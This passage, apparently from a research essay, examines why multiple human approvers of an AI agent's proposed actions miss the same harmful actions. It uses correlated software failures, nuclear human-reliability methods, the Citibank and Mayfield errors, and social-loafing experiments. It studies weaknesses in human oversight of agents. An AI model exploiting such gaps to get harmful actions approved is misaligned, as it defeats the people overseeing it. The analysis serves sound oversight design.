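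In the group trials, members saw separate displays, discussed them for as long as they liked and gave a single answer, which a randomly chosen member entered. In some sessions, each member's readings were independent of the others'. In other sessions, the software generated each gauge's reading from a random number shared by two members and another unique to each, which gave their readings of the same gauge a correlation of 0.25.

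The table below shows how the groups did at the hardest level, where the average student working alone had a d′ of 0.76. The formula columns apply the equation for equally able members to that average.

| Members | Independent displays: observed d′ | Formula | Correlated displays: observed d′ | Formula, rho 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.52 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
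| 7 | 1.37 | 2.01 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

Groups performed worse with correlated displays, as the theory predicts, and the difference across groups at this level was statistically significant. With correlated displays, doubling the group from two members to four improved performance very little. The pattern was similar in most of the easier conditions. At a moderate level of difficulty, groups of four scored 1.97 with independent displays and 1.61 with correlated ones. At the easiest level, pairs scored 2.17 with independent displays and 1.94 with correlated ones. At another level, however, groups of seven did slightly better with correlated displays, scoring 1.70 against 1.57.

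The same eight students made up all of the groups, and the pairs were drawn from the groups of four. Hays's tests use blocks of 100 trials as the observations, so they are good evidence about these students but weaker evidence about groups in general. The gain from two to seven members with correlated displays wasn't statistically significant, but a modest gain would be hard to detect with so little data.

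Groups performed worse than the formula predicted even when their members' displays were independent, and the gap widened as groups grew. Measured by the square of d′, pairs achieved about 90% of what an ideal group would, and groups of four to seven achieved between 50% and 65%. Hays found that the theory fitted the results well once the equation included extra noise that grew with group size. People may have had trouble coordinating or may have tried less hard, and a second experiment in the 2001 paper found signs of reduced effort.

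The correlated groups' closer fit to their formula is probably overstated. Rho is the correlation between the students' impressions, but the 0.25 was the correlation between the displays, and the students added noise when reading the gauges. Working alone, they used only about 59% of the information on the screen. If that loss came from lapses the students didn't share, the correlation between their impressions was nearer 0.15, and a group of seven should have reached about 1.5 instead of the observed 1.19.

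Discussion did let the groups give more weight to members with better information, which counting votes cannot do. They did this in one set of trials where two of the four members saw clear displays and the other two saw noisy ones, even though nobody told them about the difference. Hays estimated the weights from how closely the group's answers followed each member's display.

But social habits also hurt the groups' performance. Groups often gave too little weight to a quiet student who was one of the best individual performers. The group's d′ was 1.48 when she had one of the clear displays, and 1.95 or 1.69 when she had a noisy one, depending on who else had the clear displays. In another condition, a student who had twice kept the others waiting by arriving late received a negative weight, meaning that the group's answers tended to go against her display. Each of these observations rests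 on one person, and Hays's explanations for them are guesses. Still, approvers who discuss a case won't necessarily reach the ideal group's figure just by sharing their impressions.

### The nuclear industry's shortcut

Engineers who assess the risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant face the same multiplication problem when they estimate how likely a colleague is to miss an operator's mistake. They can rarely measure rho or phi for the task in question. Since the early 1980s, many have used the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983).

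THERP has the analyst choose one of five levels of dependence between two human actions. Each level comes with an equation that turns *N*, the ordinary failure rate of the second action, into its failure rate once the first has failed. Applied to approvers who each miss 10% of harmful actions, the levels work out like this:

| Dependence | Second approver's miss rate after the first has missed | With N = 10% | Both miss |
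|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Each equation moves the second person's failure rate a fixed fraction of the way from *N* to 1. The fraction is one-twentieth for low dependence, one-seventh for moderate and one-half for high. When both approvers have the same miss rate, this fraction equals phi, so THERP is the phi formula with phi limited to 0, 0.05, 0.14, 0.5 or 1. The earlier example, with a phi of 0.25, falls between moderate and high dependence.

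An organisation with no data can start this way. It can ask whether its two approvers are more like strangers working from different records or teammates reading the same screen, pick a dependence level, and see whether the second approval still looks worthwhile. Even low dependence implies that the second approver, however skilled, will miss at least 5% of the harmful actions that the first one misses. If each approver missed one harmful action in a thousand, the joint miss rate would be one in a million under independence, but about one in 20,000 under low dependence.

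The handbook's fractions, though, were assumptions without evidence behind them, as Yang and Park discuss in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Choosing the level is also a matter of judgment, and going from moderate to high more than doubles the joint miss rate. THERP also holds phi constant however rare errors become, while under the bell-curve model the same shared noise gives a phi of 0.25 at a 10% miss rate and 0.12 at 1%. A level that suits an approver's difficult cases could therefore be too pessimistic for the easy ones.

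The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a more detailed method in 2021. According to the NRC, older models base dependence on what two actions have in common, while its own method also accounts for how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second action. For approvers, that would mean examining how a colleague's mistaken "yes" affects the next person. It might, for instance, put a reassuring tick on the screen or move the request into a queue that people expect to be safe. Part of the correlation would then come from the approval process itself, and an organisation could reduce that part by changing the process.

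## Why do competent approvers miss the same harmful actions?

Two competent approvers tend to miss the same harmful actions, even if they work equally hard and never speak to each other. Some requests are hard for anyone to judge. Approvers also depend on the same information, so a mistake in it can mislead all of them. The second approver often knows that the first said yes, which makes another yes more likely.

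### Some requests are harder than others

Suppose 90% of harmful actions are fairly easy to recognise, and each approver misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, like the deletion of "bookings_old", and each approver misses 55% of those. The average miss rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55%, or 10%, as in the earlier examples. Suppose too that among the easy requests, one approver's miss doesn't make another's any more likely, and that the same holds among the hard ones. Under the one-veto rule, this is what gets through out of 1,000 harmful actions:

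| Approvers | Easy ones missed (of 900) | Hard ones missed (of 100) | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 30.3 | 3.25% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 16.6 | 1.7% | 0.1% |

Hard requests make up a tenth of the harmful actions that reach the first approver, but 55 of the 100 that this approver misses. The second approver is just as good but gets a harder set of cases, and so misses 32.5% of the harmful actions instead of 10%. A third would miss just over half of those the second misses. A manager who later learned which actions were harmful might think the second approver careless for catching only two-thirds of the remaining ones when the first had caught nine-tenths.

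The general result comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions together and taking the majority's output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when the versions' failures would be independent. For each input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If we pick two programmers at random and they work separately, both programs fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives

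$$P(\text{both fail})=\overline{\theta^2}=m^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where *m* is the average failure rate. Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the *m*² part. So failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally likely to cause a failure. In the approvers' example, the variance is 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.10)² + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.10)², or 0.0225. Adding that to 0.01 gives the 3.25% in the table, and dividing it by *m*(1 − *m*) gives phi, which here is 0.25.

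Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If we pick the condition at random and toss both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't affect each other, but they land tails together slightly more often because they share the condition.

The correlation between approvers' misses depends on how much difficulty varies between actions, not on how high it is. If approvers missed 55% of every kind of harmful action, their misses would be independent, although two of them together would still let through 30%. When failures are rare, even slight variation in difficulty matters a great deal. In one hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee's paper, a program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of programmers'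 versions fail. Five versions voting by majority fail about a hundred times less often than one version, whereas they would fail more than 100,000 times less often if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the difficulty figures because hardly anyone had measured them.

Varying difficulty also weakens the case for majority approval. In the approvers' example, each person gets the hard requests wrong more often than right, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to get them wrong. Three voters approve 57% of the hard harmful actions, five approve 59%, and a very large group would approve nearly all of them. Across all harmful actions, the miss rate falls from 10% with one approver to 6.4% with three and 6.0% with five, then climbs back towards 10% as more are added. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar pattern in one of their cases, where seven versions did better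 than any larger number. Under the one-veto rule, an additional approver can never let more harmful actions through.

The formula gives the average over randomly chosen pairs, and a particular pair can do better. Two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. Similarly, an accountant may easily spot harmful actions that a database engineer finds hard to spot, and vice versa.

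### Twenty-seven programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests.

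The experimenters then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a program they had good reason to trust. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. At these individual failure rates, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

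One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them too. The Irvine program failed on only 936 of the million tests, so by chance alone the two programs would probably never have failed on the same test. If the Irvine program had been used to check the Virginia program, it would have been wrong every time the Virginia program was, even though it was right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

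Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. A program could decide whether three points lay on a straight line by examining the angle they formed, but two different angles meant "yes" and more than one student remembered only one. Two programs with this fault failed 231 and 37 tests, and the first failed every test that the second did. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

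Varying difficulty is only one possible explanation. Knight and Leveson point out that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes unique to individual programmers and leave the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the resulting trade-off, in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Training could do the same to approvers if it corrected individual lapses but left the blind spots that everyone has, including the trainer.

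In the experiment, students wrote small programs to solve one problem, and Knight and Leveson say the result might not extend to other programs. But drawing the students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the conditions under which people write programs would do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

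Writing a program is also a different job from judging a request, and searching images is a closer comparison. According to *Errors in visual search*, people's misses seem almost random when the target is clearly visible, but they miss hard-to-see targets more consistently. A second look should therefore find more of the missed targets that are clearly visible than of those that are hard to see. If reviewing an AI agent's actions is similar, a second approver will mostly catch harmful actions that the first could have caught but happened to miss.

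### A belief that everyone shares

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it paid off the loans three years early instead. Some of the lenders refused to return the money, and a trial court ruled that they could keep it. If that ruling had stood, the mistake would have cost Citibank $500 million, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022.

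Citibank's software, Flexcube, could handle the transaction only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the loan in full. To keep the principal from leaving the bank, they had to set three fields to redirect it to an internal account. The person who entered the payment set only one. A second person checked the entry, and a third, a Citibank manager, gave final approval. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the case, found that all three believed one field was enough. The appeals court kept the substance of his findings in its opinion, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

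Because all three people shared that belief, the second and third could only confirm that the entry matched it. A fourth person with the same belief would have approved the payment too. Someone who knew about the other two fields could have stopped it, even with less experience moving large sums.

The case shows how a check by three people can amount to a check by one, but we can't tell from one disaster how often this happens. Nobody sues over a wrong payment that the second person stopped, so court records include only the failures of three-person approval.

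In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a request that everyone misjudges has a difficulty of 100%, so adding approvers doesn't help. Suppose a shared false belief makes all approvers miss the same 4% of harmful actions, and each approver independently misses another 6%. One approver then misses 10%, two together miss 4.4%, three miss 4.02%, and no number of them can get below 4%. The arithmetic is the same for actions that bypass approval altogether, except that the actions missed here are recorded as approved by everyone.

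Approvers of an AI agent's actions can easily make the same mistake if they all read a summary that the agent wrote. An accurate summary saves them time, but if the agent wrongly describes "bookings_old" as a copy of data held elsewhere, five approvers who rely on the summary will all have the same false belief about the database. The summary is also most likely to be wrong when accuracy matters most, because an agent that mistakes a database for a copy will propose deleting it for that reason and then give approvers the same reason. AWS's advice to show approvers the agent's reasoning is still sensible, because a knowledgeable person may spot the flaw, but someone without that knowledge may just find the explanation convincing.

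Approvers miss the same harmful actions when the approval screen is adequate for most requests but misleading for a few. One example is a screen that shows a usually accurate summary, which people have good reason to trust. If the screen instead made every request equally hard to judge, approvers would miss many harmful actions, but their misses would be independent.

### Knowing that a colleague said yes

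On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify it. An FBI computer search produced twenty candidates, and an FBI examiner concluded that the print belonged to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May.

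All three were wrong. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, describes what happened next. On 19 May, an independent expert whom Mayfield's lawyers had selected and the court had appointed also attributed the print to Mayfield. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks there, and the FBI later apologised to him and his family.

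The verifier and the unit chief both knew that a colleague had already identified Mayfield. A panel of outside fingerprint experts convened by the FBI named this knowledge as one of the main causes of the error and called the later examinations "tainted". The expert Mayfield's lawyers chose also knew the FBI's conclusion. In a later talk, he described finding eight matching details and said, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

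The DOJ Office of the Inspector General was more cautious than the panel, and had more time and evidence. It found too little evidence to conclude that the verifier's knowledge had caused this error, though it thought such knowledge could cause others. It put more weight on how alike the two men's prints were. Examiners had used ten of the same details in the Madrid print to identify first Mayfield and later Daoud. A computer search of millions of prints makes such a resemblance more likely, because it finds the closest wrong candidates along with any right one. One member of the outside panel had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in fourteen years on a certification board, and all but one began with a computer search. The Madrid print was therefore a hard case that might have misled several examiners even if none had known another's answer.

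The Inspector General also found that the examiners had reasoned backwards, seeing features in Mayfield's known print and then "finding" them in the blurred parts of the Madrid print. Five of the details they marked as matches had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. Their early conclusion changed what they saw in ambiguous evidence. A colleague's verdict might likewise change how a second approver sees a request, not just how readily they reject it.

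The laboratory's routine gave verifiers little reason to disagree. If one did, the dispute went to a supervisor, whose ruling could imply that one of two colleagues had made a mistake. The unit chief said he hadn't had to settle one since taking the job in 2001, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought this might mean that first examiners were careful because they expected a check, or that the check screened out few errors, but we can't tell which from the lack of disputes alone.

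Reviewers who know an earlier verdict can still disagree with it. The FBI prepared a chart for the Spanish police showing fifteen points of similarity with Mayfield's print, but on 13 April it learned that the police had found no match. A week later the FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to explain its conclusion. The Spanish police then looked again and matched the print to Daoud.

Deference makes a second approver less useful. Suppose each approver misses 10% of harmful actions when judging alone, and the second copies the first one's "yes" half the time and judges independently otherwise. Together they miss half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. This corresponds to "high dependence" in the nuclear industry's method. In this model, phi equals the share of cases in which the second approver defers.

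Even an approver who examines every request properly has a good reason to be more lenient when a colleague has already approved it. In the running example, one request in a hundred is harmful, but only about one in 970 of those that the first approver accepts. The second approver should therefore want nearly ten times as much evidence of harm before rejecting one. If the second approver would otherwise miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly reject 2% of acceptable ones, the adjustment changes those rates to about 28% and 0.3% under the standard bell curves. The pair then misses 2.8% of harmful actions instead of 1%, even though their impressions are independent. The adjustment may still be right, depending on how bad each kind of error is.

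### When harmful actions are rare

People become more willing to conclude that nothing is there when targets are rare, whether or not anyone has checked before them. In the first experiment on this effect, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experience doesn't make people immune, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites similar findings for trained radiologists and airport security officers.

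*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* suggests that searchers may demand stronger evidence before they report a target, or give up sooner when they haven't found one. Giving up sooner is worse than only raising the threshold for reporting, because an approver who stops reading before the line that reveals the harm has less evidence to judge by.

When harmful actions are rare, every approver misses more of them, and the miss rate of a pair rises proportionately more than an individual's. If two independent approvers' individual miss rates rose fourfold, from 7% to 30%, the share of harmful actions missed by both would rise eighteenfold, from about 0.5% to 9%.

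Laboratory tests of approvers can easily hide this effect. Half of the requests that Hossain and colleagues gave their volunteers were harmful. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets appear well under 1% of the time, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. If an agent's harmful requests are about as rare, the same volunteers would probably miss more of them in ordinary work than they did in the experiment.

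## Do people check less carefully when someone else is checking too?

People often pay less attention when they know someone else is checking too, so each approver in a pair may miss more than they would alone. In one laboratory experiment, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system made a quarter fewer checks than people who did it alone. In a later experiment, people who shared the job each found a quarter fewer of the system's failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. But most participants in such experiments have been students doing short tasks, and in the later experiment the drop in failures found disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance.

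### Why sharing a task reduces effort

Social loafing is the loss of effort when people share a task. Approvers who loaf each miss more actions, including some they would have caught alone. This differs from the correlation discussed so far, in which approvers miss the same actions.

The usual explanation comes from a 1993 review by the psychologists Karau and Williams. As Cymek and colleagues summarise it, people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect it to help achieve something they value. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful, and an engineer could spend ten minutes finding out what "bookings_old" contains. If nobody else is checking, that kind of effort could prevent harm once in a hundred requests. If a colleague who catches nine harmful actions in ten is checking too, the engineer's effort matters only for the one request in a thousand that is harmful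 and that the colleague misses, so the same work is a tenth as likely to make a difference.

According to *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Karau and Williams found that people loaf more when nobody can judge their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when their partner is skilled at it, and when the partners' contributions duplicate each other. Two-person approval can easily meet all these conditions. Both approvers get the same request, nearly every request is harmless, and the log shows two identical approvals whether or not anyone read the request carefully.

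By the same reasoning, people with a weak partner should try harder, because their own effort is more likely to decide the outcome. Psychologists call this social compensation, and Domeinski and colleagues examined it alongside loafing in a 2007 study of people monitoring an automated system. An approver might check a request more carefully if a new colleague has accepted it than if the team's expert has. People also tend to do simple, well-practised tasks better in front of others, and may try harder to compete if everyone can see who did what.

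### Monitoring a machine in pairs

The task in Cymek and colleagues' 2016 experiment resembles an approver's work, because participants had to decide how carefully to check proposals from a machine they believed was reliable but not perfect. Thirty-six people, all but one students, ran a simulated chemical plant. While doing sums and changing coolant, they monitored an automated system that reported the state of one reaction chamber after another and proposed an action, such as lowering the temperature. To check a report fully, they had to click on two of the plant's raw measurements. If they did nothing for five seconds, the report disappeared.

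Some participants believed they were working alone. Others met a partner, sat next to them behind a partition, and learned that they would share the monitoring and be judged only on their joint performance. Everyone saw 144 reports over about 48 minutes. The system never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they caught.

People working alone fully checked 112.28 reports on average, while members of pairs checked 84.56 each, or 25% fewer (p = .03). Together, pairs covered 125.00 reports, counting a report as checked if at least one partner checked it.

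People working alone skipped 22% of the reports. If two people each skipped 22% independently, both would skip the same report 4.9% of the time, so together they would check about 137 of the 144. The table compares this with how many the pairs actually checked, and with how many two independent people would check if each checked only as often as the members of pairs did.

| | Reports checked (of 144) | Reports nobody checked |
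|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 112.3 | 31.7 |
| Two independent people at the pair members' rate | 119.5 | 24.5 |
| Pairs, as observed | 125.0 | 19.0 |
| Two independent people at the solo rate | 137.0 | 7.0 |

Adding a partner therefore reduced the number of unchecked reports by 40%, about half the 78% expected if two people had checked independently at the solo rate. The shortfall arose because each partner checked less, not because both skipped the same reports, since pairs covered slightly more reports than their members' individual rates would predict.

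Pairs did not differ significantly from people working alone (p = .18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a partner, but the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the pairs' advantage of roughly −6 to +31 reports. That range includes both no benefit and the full 25 extra reports that two independent people would have covered. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the reported degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis counted each pair twice. The experiment provides better evidence that individuals check less when paired than it does that pairs are no better than one person.

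The gap also widened during the session, as people working alone began checking slightly more often and members of pairs slightly less. Pairs did better in the first two of the twelve blocks, but their lead then almost vanished. A company that tried a two-approver rule for a week could therefore overestimate its benefit. Asking the approvers might not reveal the problem, since members of pairs didn't report significantly less motivation than people working alone.

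Two earlier studies, one by Domeinski and colleagues and the other *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), also found that people check less when they believe they have a partner. The studies provided little evidence about how pairs compare with one person, because people working alone already checked almost everything.

### What individual feedback changes

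*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two more experiments in which people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. This time, the system had failures for them to find. Participants worked alone, in pairs that expected only a joint evaluation, or in pairs that expected individual feedback after the experiment.

People in pairs who expected only a joint evaluation each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working alone, so adding a second person helped. This fits Karau and Williams's account, since only the prospect of individual evaluation differed between the two groups of pairs. To give approvers similar feedback, though, an organisation would have to know which of the actions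 they approved were harmful.

Making people accountable doesn't always improve their performance. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling pilots of highly automated aircraft they would be accountable had no significant effect on how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the comparison was made afterwards, and careful people may simply be more inclined to say they feel accountable. In *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), an experiment on routine error-checking, Conte and Jacobs found that accountability can improve both accuracy and the time people spend on the task. They also found that a backup can make it either clearer or less clear who is accountable, depending on the backup's status.

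Some teams do no better than individuals even though there is no evidence that their members are loafing. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using automated aids. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid hadn't flagged and to follow an instruction from the aid that other information contradicted. Cymek and colleagues point out that this experiment did not measure how much each person checked. The crews may have loafed, or both members may have tried hard and trusted the same faulty aid.

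Approving an agent's harmful proposal is most like following a wrong instruction from an automated aid. Skitka and colleagues found that people made this mistake less often after training about their tendency to over-rely on automation, but the training didn't help them notice problems the aid had failed to flag.

### Looking without noticing

An approver can also put in less effort without skipping anything. In *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the experimenters could record how much of each board a student uncovered and how long it took.

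One group of students inspected the boards alone. The other group believed that a robot arm called Panda had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but the robot missed five defects in the last quarter. Students following the robot found 3.30 of these five on average, compared with 4.23 for students working alone.

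Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how much of the boards they uncovered (around 90%), how long they searched or how hard they said they had tried. The paper suggests that students following the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. If approvers do the same, a company won't detect it by logging how long they keep a request open or whether they scroll to the bottom.

The result may look more certain than it is, because the reported p = .029 matches a one-sided test. The experimenters had predicted the direction of the difference in advance, but a two-sided test would give about .06, just above the usual .05 threshold.

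The rarity of defects, and not only loafing, could have made the students following the robot miss more. They came across no unmarked defects in the first 240 pictures and five in the last 80, whereas students working alone came across 24 in every block of 80. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need people who work alone and face equally rare defects. Both problems affect second approvers, because a good first approver makes harmful actions rarer and gives the second a reason to relax. When Cymek and Manzey studied two people checking in turn in 2022, the second person also checked less over time after seeing that the first rarely made mistakes.

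But the second inspection still helped. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects, and the students who followed it found two-thirds of those. If they left its correct marks in place, only about 1.7 defects per session went unmarked, compared with about 19 when students worked alone. Had the students following the robot been as alert as those working alone, about 0.8 would have gone unmarked.

### Groups larger than two

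Loafing may also explain part of the larger groups' shortfall in the gauge-reading experiments of Sorkin, Hays and West, who concluded after the second experiment that members were putting less effort into their individual tasks.

We can estimate the possible loss of effort from the first experiment, where efficiency, measured by the square of d′, was about 90% for pairs and 50% to 65% for groups of four to seven. If members combine their judgments perfectly but each loses the same fraction of their d′, the group's d′ falls by that fraction too. An efficiency of 90% would then mean each member had lost about 5% of their d′, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95. Efficiencies of 50% to 65% would mean losses of about 19% to 29%.

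These losses raise the miss rate more than their size suggests. For the approver in the running example, if false rejections stay at 2%, losing 5% of d′ raises the miss rate from 10% to about 13%, and losing 25% raises it to about 33%. These estimates probably overstate the effect of reduced effort, because they attribute the first experiment's entire shortfall to it, including any part caused by the students' trouble coordinating.

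### How much loafing cancels the gain?

If two approvers work independently and each misses bad actions at the same rate, the chance that both miss a given bad action is that rate squared. A pair is therefore no better than one person once each member's miss rate has risen to the square root of what it would be alone. For example, if one person working alone would miss 4% of bad actions, a pair loses its advantage once each member misses 20%.

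| Miss rate alone | Miss rate in a pair that cancels the gain | Fall in the share each person catches |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 32% | 24% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

The better the approvers are, the less loafing it takes to cancel the gain from adding a second one. If two approvers would each miss 10% of harmful actions alone, but each caught a quarter fewer when paired, as the 2018 participants did with failures, the pair would miss slightly more than one approver working alone. Less skilled approvers would keep some of the gain. At the 24.2% miss rate that Hossain and colleagues found with their best interface, a pair with the same loss would miss about 19%, compared with 6% if nobody loafed.

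If two approvers tend to miss the same harmful actions, a smaller drop in care is enough to cancel the benefit of having the second one. Suppose each would miss 10% of harmful actions alone, and their misses have a phi correlation of 0.25. Together they are no better than one approver working alone once each misses about 23.5%, which means each catches 15% fewer harmful actions than it would alone.

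### Sagan's guards

Sagan warned about extra guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, gives the numbers behind Sagan's illustration of loafing. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are 60% effective each, three are 45% effective each, and six are 0% effective.

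If *n* guards succeed or fail independently, each with probability *e* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-e)^n$. The table shows this chance under Sagan's assumption and four alternatives. Two of the alternatives are Bunn's, and in these each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 in one and 0.95 in the other.

| Guards | No loafing | Minus 15 points each (Sagan) | Minus 5 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
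|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 84.0% | 91.0% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 95.7% | 90.4% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 97.4% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 55.6% | 98.2% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 0% | 98.4% | 91.2% | 99.5% |

On Sagan's assumption, two guards do best, four are barely better than one, and five are much worse than one. These results depend heavily on how much each guard's reliability drops when another is added. If it drops by 5 points, the guards' combined reliability rises until there are seven of them and falls below that of a single guard only at fifteen.

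The result also depends on subtracting a fixed amount of effectiveness for each added guard. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, reliability peaks at five guards and doesn't drop below a single guard's until there are fourteen. Bunn finds this version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people running them evidently don't believe that a handful of guards is useless. Two guards are more reliable than one in all of these versions.

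Bunn notes that there were no public data on how strongly the number of guards affects their effort. Adding guards might even make them try harder. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. An overworked approver might similarly stop trying to read requests properly, but sending every request to two people would add to that workload.

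In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, loafing made the extra guards less useful but did not by itself make the site less secure. The site became less secure when hiring more guards let in more infiltrators, and loafing then made the damage worse.

### Leaving it to the others

Sagan assumed a loss of effort, which economists have tried to derive from each person's incentives. Mukhopadhaya (2003) does this for juries in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*. Paying attention in court takes effort, and jurors have less reason to make that effort when others can do it for them. A larger jury may therefore reach worse verdicts than a smaller one. Condorcet's argument that larger groups decide better does not account for this, because it assumes that a juror is equally well informed whatever the size of the jury.

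The prediction depends on all jurors choosing the same level of effort. In *A note on: jury size and the free rider problem* (2006), Spencer, Levine and Bag show that if jurors settle into different roles, accuracy can rise to a maximum at some jury size and stay there as more people join. Among approvers, this might mean that one person reads every request while the others just sign. The extra signatures would not affect accuracy, and the organisation might not notice this until that person was away.

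Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, offers a model that closely matches the one-veto rule. Each of *n* people looks independently for an error, which is present with probability *p*. Each person misses it with probability *q*, and reducing *q* takes effort that costs them *c*(*q*). If everyone misses the error, each person pays a penalty *B*. Each therefore chooses the *q* that minimises their own expected penalty plus their cost of effort. When everyone makes the same choice, it satisfies

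$$p\,q^{\,n-1}B=-c'(q)$$

The left side is how much a person's expected penalty falls for each unit by which they reduce *q*, and the right side is how much the extra effort costs. With more colleagues, $q^{\,n-1}$ shrinks, so people put in less effort and *q* rises. To get the joint miss rate, multiply both sides by *q* and divide by *pB*:

$$q^n=\frac{-q\,c'(q)}{pB}$$

The numerator, $-q\,c'(q)$, measures the effort a person needs to reduce their miss rate by a given proportion, such as 1%. If this effort is the same however low the miss rate already is, the right side is constant, and adding people reduces the work each person does without changing the joint miss rate. Someone who misses 10% alone will miss 32% in a pair and 46% in a group of three, so each group will still miss 10%.

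Adding approvers lowers the joint miss rate if each further 1% reduction in an approver's own miss rate takes more effort than the one before, and raises it if each takes less. The joint miss rate could rise if most of an approver's effort goes into understanding the request. For example, an approver may need half an hour to find out what "bookings_old" is for, but only a minute after that to check for a backup. If several colleagues are also checking, the approver might never spend that half hour.

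Cheng's model leaves out professional pride and personal blame. If people were penalized for every harmful action they missed, even when a colleague caught it, each person's incentive to check would not depend on the number of colleagues, and nobody would gain by leaving the work to others. The prospect of individual feedback may have had a similar effect in the 2018 experiments.

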